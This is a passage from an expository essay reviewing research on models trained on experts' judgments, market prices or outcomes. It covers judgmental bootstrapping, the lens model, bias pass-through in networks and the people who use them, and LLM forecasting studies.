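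A company running such a loop may not be able to tell whether its model is becoming more or less accurate. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, point out that if the company scores each new model against its experts' latest judgments, the model can score very well while both the model and the experts become less accurate. Their experiment used a packing puzzle with a known best answer, which 1,408 people solved with suggestions from models of varying quality. People improved on the suggestions at many quality levels, although they sometimes submitted a worse answer than the one suggested, and paying them for performance made no difference. Extrapolating from these responses, Sühr and colleagues estimate that repeated retraining would level off at about 92% of the best possible score, which they could calculate only because they knew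 the right answers.

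## Statistical models fitted to experts' own judgments

Long before machine learning became common, psychologists fitted statistical models to an expert's judgments and then used the models in the expert's place, a method called judgmental bootstrapping. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated resampling method.) *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviews the method's uses in forecasting and traces it to a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. The model of a typical expert matched the ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. Like the experts, it put too much weight on the length of the ear.

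### How to build a model of an expert

The method has three steps:

1. Ask the expert to forecast many cases, and record the facts the expert used for each one. Psychologists call these facts cues.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the expert's forecasts from the cues. It usually has the form $a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$, where each $x$ is a cue and each $b$ is the weight the expert appears to give it.
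3. Put the cues for a new case into the formula and use the result as the forecast.

Suppose an analyst forecasts growth for 100 companies, and a regression fitted to those forecasts gives the formula 3 + 0.6 × last year's growth − 0.1 × debt as a percentage of assets. For a company that grew 10% and has debt equal to 20% of its assets, the formula gives 3 + 6 − 2 = 7%. The analyst might forecast 5% for such a company on one day and 9% on another, but the formula always gives 7%. Neither the fitting nor the forecast uses the companies' actual growth in the year being forecast.

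For models fitted to experts' judgments, Armstrong recommends using few cues, at least five experts, and more than 100 cases if the cases come from real data. He recommends such models mainly for problems where outcomes are missing or badly recorded. Where good outcome data exist, he expects a model trained on those data to be more accurate.

### The lens model equation

Why would a copy be more accurate than the original? The usual answer comes from the lens model, a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for studying judgment. It uses two regressions on the same cues, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the expert's forecast. The expert's accuracy $r$, meaning the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, then splits up exactly:

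$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $R_e$ is cue predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the best straight-line formula for predicting them.
- $R_s$ is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the expert's forecasts and the best straight-line formula for predicting those.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the expert weights the cues in roughly the right proportions.
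- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert knows something useful that the formula misses, such as a fact outside the list of cues or a way in which two cues interact.

The accuracy of the expert's model is $G R_e$. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes the model as a judge with perfect consistency, which no human has. The model gains accuracy from this consistency, but without the $C$ term it loses any knowledge that the formula couldn't capture.

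For an expert with $G = 0.9$, $R_e = 0.7$, $R_s = 0.8$ and $C = 0.1$, the first term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 and the second is 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.043, so the expert's accuracy is about 0.55. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and a formula fitted to the outcomes would reach 0.70. The gap between 0.63 and 0.70 comes from the expert's imperfect weights, which the model has copied.

Low consistency can come from a complicated rule as well as from noise. Even an expert who follows such a rule perfectly will have an $R_s$ below 1, because a linear model can't reproduce it.

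### Goldberg's clinicians

The best-known test is *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970). It used records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, in roughly equal numbers. Each record consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient from least to most psychotic from these scores alone. Goldberg fitted a separate regression to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the regression's predictions with the diagnoses.

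The models were more accurate than 86% of the psychologists whose judgments they were fitted to, but not by much. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. The advantage also held on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to ratings of 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 79% of comparisons. When he used ratings of only 86 patients, the figure was still 72%.

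The best linear formula for the diagnosis reached 0.46. That figure is slightly inflated because Goldberg fitted and scored the formula on the same patients, but a simple rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two reached 0.44. So modelling a typical psychologist closed only about a sixth of the gap between the psychologist and the best formula. Most of the remaining gap came from how the psychologists weighted the scores ($G$ was 0.68), and their models kept those weights.

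The average of the 29 psychologists' ratings had an accuracy of 0.35, and a model fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, so modeling the average could add little. A developer who trains on consensus earnings forecasts should probably expect a similar result, since the consensus is already an average.

Goldberg also quotes an earlier warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about how much some piece of information matters, a model of those judges will reproduce it. Averaging experts' judgments leaves their common bias in place for the same reason.

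### When experts beat their models

From the lens model equation, the model is more accurate than the expert whenever

$$G R_e (1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left side is what the model gains from consistency, and the right side is the expert's extra knowledge. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) compared conditions of this kind with results from many studies and concluded that models improve judgments slightly in almost any realistic task. He therefore thought people could apply the method "blindly" where outcome data are missing.

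Later data show that the condition is easy to meet because $C$ is small on average. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model statistics for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The averages were 0.81 for $G$, 0.79 for $R_e$, 0.80 for $R_s$ and only 0.05 for $C$. With the first three values, an expert would need a $C$ of about 0.35 to match the model. Average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for their models, though the model figure is probably somewhat too high because the models weren't tested on new cases. The models' advantage was larger when outcomes were more predictable and when people were less consistent or less experienced.

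The advantage looks smaller for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analysed 35 studies covering 52 tasks, excluding studies that gave people feedback during the task. Models raised the correlation by 0.07 on average, by 0.12 for novices and by 0.03 for experts. The range of uncertainty for experts, −0.07 to 0.10, includes zero. In a subset of the studies, correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall gain to 0.23 and made it larger for experts than for novices, so the difference isn't robust.

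Going by the results they list for individual tasks, the model was more accurate in 35, the people were more accurate in 11, and the other 6 were ties. The median gain was 0.04. Among the tasks where people did better were these:

| Task | People judging | Model's correlation minus theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating IQ from ink-blot test results | 10 clinicians (two sets of results) | −0.17 and −0.14 |
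| Estimating IQ from ink-blot test results | 5 students | −0.19 |
| Predicting which life insurance agents would succeed | 16 agency managers | −0.08 |
| Forecasting sales | 24 psychology students | −0.07 |
| Detecting theft from lie-detector charts | 6 polygraph interpreters | −0.06 |
| Deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant | 40 general practitioners | −0.05 |

By the algebra above, people did better in these tasks because their judgments contained something useful that a straight-line formula missed. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the people and the model tied exactly. For professional security analysts, the group closest to earnings forecasters, the model did slightly better, by 0.03 and 0.06.

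Armstrong's review covers eleven comparisons in psychology, education, personnel, marketing and finance. Models were more accurate than experts in eight, less accurate in one and about equal in two. They also did better in three studies of factory production decisions. Nearly all of this work concerns separate cases, such as applicants or patients, and little research has examined series that unfold over time, such as a company's earnings.

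In one of the finance studies, the result depended heavily on the form of the cues. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 large companies had gone bankrupt, and found that the officers usually beat the models fitted to their judgments. Goldberg reanalysed the data after transforming the cues, which were badly skewed, and the share of officers whose model was more accurate than they were rose from 23% to 72%. Figures in company accounts are often skewed, so a poor choice of formula could easily hide a model's advantage.

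### What correlation leaves out

Nearly all of these results are correlations, and a correlation doesn't change if every forecast rises by the same amount. If an analyst's forecasts are always 50 cents too high, they still correlate perfectly with reported earnings. The studies therefore show that modelling an expert removes noise, but they provide no evidence about constant optimism.

Goldberg required the psychologists to spread their ratings over the scale in a fixed bell-shaped pattern, so none of them could show a constant bias by rating patients as more psychotic across the board. Goldberg treats this as an advantage, because psychologists who disagreed about how common psychosis was could still be compared fairly. But it also means the study can't show whether a model fitted to a psychologist's ratings would inherit a constant bias.

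In theory, a regression fitted to an expert's forecasts keeps all of the expert's constant bias, no matter how much better its predictions correlate with outcomes than the expert's do. The same is true of any model that uses forecasts as labels.

A fuller score shows how much this can matter. Let skill be 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes, so that perfect forecasts score 1 and someone who always forecasts the average outcome scores 0. Then

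$$\text{skill} = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_f}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar f - \bar y}{s_y}\right)^2$$

where $s_f$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes (a measure of how widely they vary) and $\bar f$ and $\bar y$ are their averages. The second term penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes constant bias. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, a paper on checking weather models, uses a similar breakdown and concludes that squared correlation measures potential skill and not actual skill.

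Suppose the expert from the worked example makes forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes do and are too high by half a standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Correlation | Skill if the expert had no constant bias | Skill with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.55 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| Model of the expert | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Formula fitted to outcomes | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The model performs much better than the expert in both columns, but the bias worsens its performance by exactly as much as it worsens the expert's. The bias doesn't affect the formula fitted to outcomes, because that formula doesn't use the expert's forecasts.

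Only one of Armstrong's eleven comparisons measured the size of errors in the units of the forecast. Ashton, Ashton and Davis (1994) asked 13 managers to forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in a year, given figures for the first one, two or three quarters. The model had a smaller average error than the manager in 11 cases, the same error in one and a larger error in one. The average improvement was 6.4%, and the models' largest errors were about 80% as large as the managers'.

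Even this study doesn't settle whether the models inherited the managers' biases, because it averaged the errors without regard to direction. Forecasts that are always 50 pages too high get the same score as forecasts that are 50 pages too high half the time and 50 too low the rest. The modest improvement would be expected if modelling removed some noise and left the bias alone, but other explanations would fit too. A model trained on actual advertising sales was more accurate than the models of the managers.

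### Consistent use of the wrong rule

Correlations do reveal some biases that differ between kinds of case. If an expert gives too much weight to one cue, the forecasts will be too high where that cue is high and too low where it is low. This error reduces $G$, and the model inherits it. Armstrong describes a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated with how suspicious the patient seemed (0.49), but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults (−0.03). A regression fitted to those predictions would consistently rate suspicious patients as more likely to become violent.

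A model can even be less accurate than its experts for this reason. In the one comparison that Armstrong counts as a loss, 116 interviewers rated Israeli military conscripts on their chance of success, and the researchers compared the ratings with later disciplinary offences. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with the outcome, and their models' had 0.216. The interviewers gave credit for independence, which Armstrong wouldn't expect to predict good discipline, and the models gave credit for it without fail. (It may still have predicted other kinds of success that the study didn't count.)

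A simple model can also fail to copy a bias. If an analyst is too optimistic only about small companies in fashionable industries, a formula that adds up separate effects for size and industry can't reproduce that combination. It would spread the optimism over other companies, leaving the average error unchanged. A modern machine learning model trained on the same data could learn the combination and would probably copy the bias much more faithfully. The old results on linear models may therefore understate how much detail of experts' biases a newer model would inherit.

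### Bail judges and job applicants

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail hearings in New York City, where judges decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial. They trained one model on outcomes, mainly whether released defendants failed to appear in court, and another on the judges' own decisions.

The model of the judges outperformed the judges, as in Goldberg's study but on a much larger scale. The judges' departures from their usual pattern, whether caused by mood or something about the defendant's appearance, seem to have added more noise than information. Judges also made an error that looks more like bias. They released nearly half of the defendants the outcome model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. If that error is part of the judges' usual pattern, a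 model of the judges would repeat it. In a simulation, ranking defendants by the outcome model reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

That simulation has to assume how jailed defendants would have behaved, because nobody can observe whether they would have come to court. Judges may have jailed them for reasons missing from the data. To check the simulation, the researchers relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being much more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and estimated what would have happened if the model had picked more of them to jail, until the total number jailed matched a stricter judge's. Every outcome needed for this comparison is known. However, the comparison tests only the model's choice of whom else to jail, so it can't show whether the model would be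 right to release someone whom even the lenient judges had jailed.

Hiring has the same problem, since an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that an algorithm can remove the bias in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough, and that otherwise it will preserve the bias or make it worse.

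Suppose recruiters wrongly believe that applicants from lesser-known colleges are weak, when 30% of them would pass an interview, the same rate as for everyone else. Consistent recruiters would interview none of them, so the records would contain no evidence against the belief. If careless recruiters interviewed 50 out of 1,000 at random, about 15 would pass, and a model trained on interview results could learn that the belief is false. A model trained to predict the recruiters' choices would still learn to reject nearly all of these applicants, because its training labels are the choices rather than the interview results.

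Cowgill tested a résumé-screening algorithm in a field experiment. Applicants picked by the algorithm but not by human screeners were about 14% more likely to pass a blind interview and receive an offer than applicants picked by both. Many of these applicants had no referral or had not attended an elite college, which suggests that the algorithm had corrected some of the screeners' bias as well as their noise. But employees of the same company decided who passed the interview. Any preference they shared with the screeners would affect the outcome itself, so neither the algorithm nor the experiment could detect it.

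An earlier version of the paper, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), adds that experts' labels may make poor training data if the experts are too consistent. This matters less for earnings forecasts, where a developer can measure the analysts' bias directly instead of inferring it from their inconsistency.

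## Controlled experiments on training labels and on people who see the output

In the bail and hiring studies, researchers could not control the experts' bias and could observe only some of the right answers. In a laboratory experiment, they can choose a task with known answers, set how biased and how noisy the labels are, and train the same model on each version of the labels.

### One network, four sets of labels

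*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with pictures of faces. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces were computer blends of a sad and a happy photograph, so every group had a right answer, and exactly half of the groups were more sad than happy. People answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points, and were right 63% of the time.

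The researchers then trained an image-recognition network four times on the 5,000 groups that these people had judged, using different labels each time. They tested each trained network on 300 new groups, half of them sad.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point | undefined |
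| True answers, with 3% switched to favor "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points | 1 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points | 5 |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points | about 17 |

The last three sets of labels have the same bias but differ in how noisy they are, so noise must account for most of the difference in the results. Training rewards the network for matching its labels. When nearly all the labels are correct, the network can predict them well from the faces, and it would match fewer of them by classifying a happy group as sad. The faces don't help predict random labels, and the network trained on those classified every group as sad, as in the earlier example of experts who label 53% of cases "up".

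People's answers fall in between. People were presumably fairly consistent about groups that were clearly sad or clearly happy, and close to guessing on the rest, where they leaned slightly towards "sad". A network that split its answers evenly between "sad" and "happy" on 70% of the groups and answered "sad" for the other 30% would have a bias of 15 points. This is only a rough picture, because the real network also got many groups wrong in both directions.

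The network trained on people's answers was slightly more accurate than the people (66% against 63%) and about five times as biased. With 300 test groups, the network's bias could plausibly be from 10 to 21 points, so its pass-through was between 3 and 7. The difference between the first two rows (1 point and 3 points) could easily be chance. Glickman and Sharot got similar results from networks with other designs.

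People were also much more biased at the start, answering "more sad" 57% of the time in the first quarter of the task and 52% after that. The network learned from all of these answers, so it partly amplified an early bias that people had mostly lost by the end of the first quarter.

### People who saw the network's answers

In the next stage, 50 new people did 150 trials alone. Their early lean towards "sad" disappeared with practice, and on average they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of 300 more trials, they then gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time.

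People's first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that group, were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first 50 trials and 61% in the last 50. The average over all 300 trials was 56.3%, which is 6.4 points above their baseline. That increase is about 40% of the network's own bias, and by the last 50 trials the figure was about 75%. So people picked up the network's bias and applied it themselves, rather than only deferring to the network on particular cases.

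Glickman and Sharot ran the same sequence with people in place of the network. Fifty people studied 100 groups along with earlier participants' answers, then judged ten new groups each. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not statistically different from the original 53%. They would probably have had a similar bias anyway, so it's hard to say how much of it they learned. Another 50 people then saw these participants' answers. The new participants' own first answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%, and showed no trend.

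This comparison changes two things at once. The human answers were much less biased than the network's (5 points instead of 15), and people may also treat answers from a computer and a person differently. To separate these two effects, the researchers misled two more groups about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first 50 trials | "More sad" in last 50 trials | Switched when the other answer differed |
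|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 51% | 61% | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 51% | 55% | 17% |
| Other people | AI | 49% | 55% | 32% |
| Other people | Other people | no trend (51% overall) | no trend | 11% |

The actual source of the answers and the source people believed they came from both affected how much bias people learned. They learned less of the network's bias when they thought its answers came from a person, and they learned some bias from ordinary human answers when they thought an AI had produced them. How willing they were to change their own answers depended mostly on which source they believed they were seeing. If this holds outside the laboratory, analysts' forecasts could influence other analysts more after a model has restated them.

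A further experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When prompted for pictures of financial managers, it produced White men 85% of the time. People picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. The experiment shows that the pictures influenced people's choices, but it can't measure signed error because the question has no agreed right answer.

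### How far this carries over to forecasts

The amplification in the face experiment depends on the network having to classify each face as "sad" or "happy". Models that output a number shouldn't amplify bias this way, so a pass-through of 5 is a poor guide to a model that predicts earnings in dollars. It's a better guide to a model trained to copy analysts' "buy" or "sell" calls, or to predict whether a company will beat expectations, especially if the calls are inconsistent and the inputs don't explain them well.

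*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a network trained to identify cancerous white blood cells using probabilities that skilled annotators had assigned to each image. Its developers first pooled these probabilities and adjusted them to match how often the annotators were right. The network reached 94% accuracy, surpassing its labels, but it kept roughly their level of certainty, which was too cautious for a model that accurate. It showed no sign of amplifying a bias in its labels, as models trained on yes/no labels can.

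The effect on people also looks weaker for numerical judgments. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. They saw estimates from an algorithm programmed to be about 25 points too high. People's estimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high, a shift of about 8% of the algorithm's bias. In a follow-up with 50 people and five times as many trials, their bias reached about 5 points, or 20% of the algorithm's. An algorithm whose errors had the same average size but random directions had no such effect, which suggests that people were learning the direction of the error. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

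People underestimated how much the biased algorithm influenced them. They rated the accurate algorithm as more influential, although the researchers measured equal changes in people's judgments from both. An analyst's statement that a model's forecast had little effect on their own would therefore be weak evidence that this was true.

Unlike analysts, people in these experiments kept seeing the algorithm's answers but not the correct ones. Analysts learn each quarter what companies earned, which should give them a chance to notice that a model's forecasts are too high. This feedback is slow for forecasts two years ahead, and it doesn't correct optimism that serves the analyst's interests. The face and dot tasks also asked ordinary people for quick judgments that they had little reason to hold firmly. These differences make it hard to turn the 8–75% range into an estimate for professional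 forecasters, though I expect them to be near the bottom of it or below.

### Training on market prices instead of outcomes

As in the face task, the labels for questions about world events are noisy, because each outcome is only yes or no. Prediction market prices are smoother labels. Traders on sites such as Polymarket buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

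Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models to match these prices. The training set was the 512 yes/no questions with the most trading on Polymarket. For each question, a model received the rules and a short news summary that another AI system had written, and produced 16 answers. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. If the market price is $q$ and the model's probability is $p$, the score is

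$$q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Scores are negative, and higher is better. Levy tested each model on the last 128 questions, which it had not yet seen when it made its forecasts.

| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −1.00 | −0.41 |
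| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | not trained |

All three small models ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. The differences between the three are small enough to be noise. Levy thinks the short summaries limited performance, and Claude improved more than the small models did when the summaries were longer.

Even a perfect copy of the market scores only −0.69 when the price is 50 cents and −0.33 when it is 90 cents. Without the average of this maximum score over the test questions, it's unclear whether −0.31 means almost perfect imitation or something well short of it.

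Levy did not check whether the models took on the market's biases. The scores measure agreement with prices, not outcomes, so the traders' errors count as correct answers. Suppose traders put a 10% chance on a type of event that happens 4% of the time. A model that answers 10% scores −0.33, and a model that correctly answers 4% scores lower, at −0.36. According to the theory for forecasts as labels, this kind of training should give a pass-through near 1. Checking this would be simple once the questions had resolved, because it requires only the signed errors of the prices and of the model on the same questions.

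How much this matters depends on how biased the prices are. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that prices can reflect thin trading, herding and participants' mistakes. Levy's choice of the most heavily traded questions should reduce the problem of thin trading, but it doesn't obviously help with herding or mistakes.

The argument for using prices anyway comes partly from a test with school arithmetic problems. Levy kept problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One model trained on the answer itself. Another trained on a simulated coin flip, so a problem with the answer 30 had a 30% chance of being labeled 100 and was otherwise labeled 0. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75% right and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for writing its answer in the correct format, got about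 68%, so training on coin flips was, if anything, less effective than rewarding the format alone.

Levy also trained models on the real outcomes of forecasting questions, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. This isn't a clean comparison with training on prices, because the questions came from other sites and the models looked up information in old versions of Wikipedia articles instead of reading summaries. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says the outcome-based results are weaker evidence because the training method had a flaw that later research showed harms calibration.

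Other researchers have successfully trained forecasting models on outcomes, even though outcomes are noisy labels. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on resolved questions. The model matched or beat the accuracy of o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and was much better calibrated.

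Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, recommend using market prices as training labels for questions with few similar cases and outcomes for questions with many. The break-even sample for expert labels reflects the same trade-off. They also point out that it will be hard to beat the market with a model trained only on prices.

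Training on a mix of market prices and outcomes doesn't necessarily remove the market's bias. Lee and colleagues describe a system by Danny Halawi and others that accepted any answer within 15 points of the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60%, the system accepted answers from 60% to 75% when the event happened, and presumably answers from 45% to 60% when it didn't. If such events happen half the time, the market price is 10 points too high. Accepted answers spread evenly over each range would average 67.5% when the event happens and 52.5% when it doesn't, or 60% overall. The outcome isn't available when the model makes a forecast, so the model would learn to answer 60%, with the market's full bias. A label that averaged the price and the outcome would halve the bias.

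They also suggest labeling a question with a later market price, after some of the uncertainty has gone. The equivalent for earnings would be to train a two-year forecast on the forecasts analysts make a year later for the same period. Based on figures from van Binsbergen and colleagues, the model would inherit an average error of about 15 cents instead of 38.

### Training on rational forecasts

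A developer who knows how the data are generated can train a model on the best possible forecast, which has neither the experts' bias nor the noise of outcomes. Gao, Jiang and Yan did this in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) with Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. They wanted to correct extrapolation, the tendency to expect recent movements to continue.

Their first test copies an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) ran on about 207 people. A computer generates a series in which each value is a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus a random shock:

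$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

When the persistence, the fraction $\rho$, is 0, each value is pure chance and the best forecast is always zero, and when it is 1, shocks last forever and the best forecast is the latest value. If $\rho$ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 20 for the next period and 8 for the one after. The model received 40 past values and forecast the next two, then received one more value and forecast again.

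To measure overreaction, Gao and colleagues compared each forecast revision with the error in the new forecast. A coefficient of 0.46 means that when the model raised its forecast by 10 points, the new forecast was on average 4.6 points too high. A coefficient of 0 means no overreaction. The coefficients in their paper are negative because they subtract the forecast from the outcome.

| Persistence | Original model | Told it is a "sophisticated rational investor" | Warned about extrapolation | Fine-tuned |
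|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The original model overreacted most when persistence was lowest, as people did in the earlier experiment. Telling it to be rational made almost no difference. Explaining extrapolation bias in a paragraph and asking the model to avoid it helped more, mainly at high persistence. Fine-tuning on about 30,000 examples of the best forecast brought every coefficient close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

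The coefficients may overstate the improvement somewhat. With zero persistence, every forecast should be zero, but the fine-tuned model's two-period-ahead forecasts averaged 6.0, up from 3.0 before fine-tuning. A revision is the new forecast minus the earlier two-period-ahead forecast, so noise in the earlier forecast pushes the coefficient towards zero even if the model still overreacts.

The one-period forecasts show more directly that the correction was real. At a persistence of 0.6, the series has a standard deviation of 25, and the best possible forecasts have a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation of the original model's forecasts was 24.9, about what it would get by repeating the latest value each time. After fine-tuning, it was 14.8.

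Nobody knows the best forecast for stock returns, so Gao and colleagues used actual returns as labels. They gave the model 12 months of returns for a company in the S&P 500, without the company's name or the dates, and asked for the next month's return. The training data ran from 2001 to 2011 and the test data from 2016 to 2024. The table shows what happened when a stock's latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, with the other months' returns held fixed.

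| | Change in next month's return |
|---|---|
| Original model's forecast | +3.9 points |
| Forecast when told to be a rational investor | +4.3 points |
| Forecast when warned about extrapolation | +2.3 points |
| Fine-tuned model's forecast | −1.2 points |
| Actual return | −0.5 points |

Fine-tuning removed the extrapolation, but the model then predicted a slightly bigger reversal than occurred. The size of the actual reversal is uncertain, with a plausible range from about −1.0 to 0. Reversals may have been stronger in the training years, in which case the model learned a correction that was slightly too large for the later period. The fine-tuned forecasts had a weak positive relationship with actual returns, while the original model's had a weak negative one.

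But fine-tuning also introduced a new bias toward optimism. The original model's forecasts averaged 1.1% a month, the same as actual returns, while the fine-tuned model's averaged 2.9%. The extrapolation test can't detect this because it compares stocks within the same month, which removes any optimism that applies to all of them. The theory for models trained on outcomes doesn't rule out this bias, because it assumes that training minimizes squared error. Fine-tuning of this kind usually teaches a model to reproduce the text of the target answer instead, and Gao and colleagues then took the model's most probable answer as its forecast.

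Gao and colleagues suggest that the extrapolation came from financial writing in the pretraining data, and perhaps from the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers. Their experiments don't test either explanation. Fine-tuning can correct the extrapolation wherever it came from, and a model could extrapolate as people do without having learned it from them.

### People forecasting with an AI assistant

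Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how a deliberately bad assistant affects people's forecasts of real events. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the dollar–ruble exchange rate and the number of commercial flights. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to follow the methods of highly accurate forecasters. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group had an older, weaker model that would not give forecasts.

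When the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the biased assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%. The helpful assistant's were too low on five and too high on one, with errors of 4% to 55%.

Average error was nevertheless 24% lower than the control group's with the helpful assistant and 28% lower with the biased one. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on this comparison. Many people's answers were wrong by orders of magnitude, possibly because they confused computing power with the price of Bitcoin, and the biased assistant happened to push them towards bigger numbers. Without that question, error was 41% lower with the helpful assistant and 29% lower with the biased one, but these figures are less reliable because the researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data.

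The medians suggest that some of the assistant's bias carried over to the people who saw its output. The table leaves out the Bitcoin question and reports error in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Group | Average error of individuals | Average error of the group's median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

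People who used the biased assistant were individually more accurate than people in the control group, but their median forecast was less accurate. This would happen if the assistant prevented wild guesses but also pulled everyone's forecasts in the same direction, because taking the median doesn't remove shared errors. However, when the Bitcoin question was included, the group with the biased assistant had the most accurate median of the three groups.

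Schoenegger and colleagues report the size of people's errors but not their direction, so readers can't calculate how much of the assistant's upward bias those people adopted. The control group also had an AI model, though a weak one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasters on the website Metaculus, notes that an experiment giving AI help to a random subset of forecasters would provide stronger evidence of cause and effect.

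*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a trial from November 2026, measures a different kind of bias. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They practiced with the right answers and then with the cautious network described above, before taking a test without help. One group saw the network's original probabilities. A second saw probabilities adjusted to fit the network's 94% accuracy, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the network's yes/no calls.

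The novices were far too confident at first. When they said 95%, they were right a little over 70% of the time. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became much better calibrated, and by the final test its members were right about 83% of the time when they said 95%. All three groups became slightly more accurate at telling the cells apart, with no clear difference between the groups. The group that saw the cautious probabilities had apparently learned to be less confident in general rather than to recognize which cells were difficult.

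As in the face experiment, a network learned from people and then changed how other people judged new cases on their own. This time the network erred in the opposite direction to the novices, so adopting some of its error improved their judgments. In earlier work by Li and colleagues (2025), cited in the trial's paper, people's confidence also moved towards that of an AI system, but this worsened calibration for the majority, who were already overconfident.

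## Earnings models trained on reported earnings

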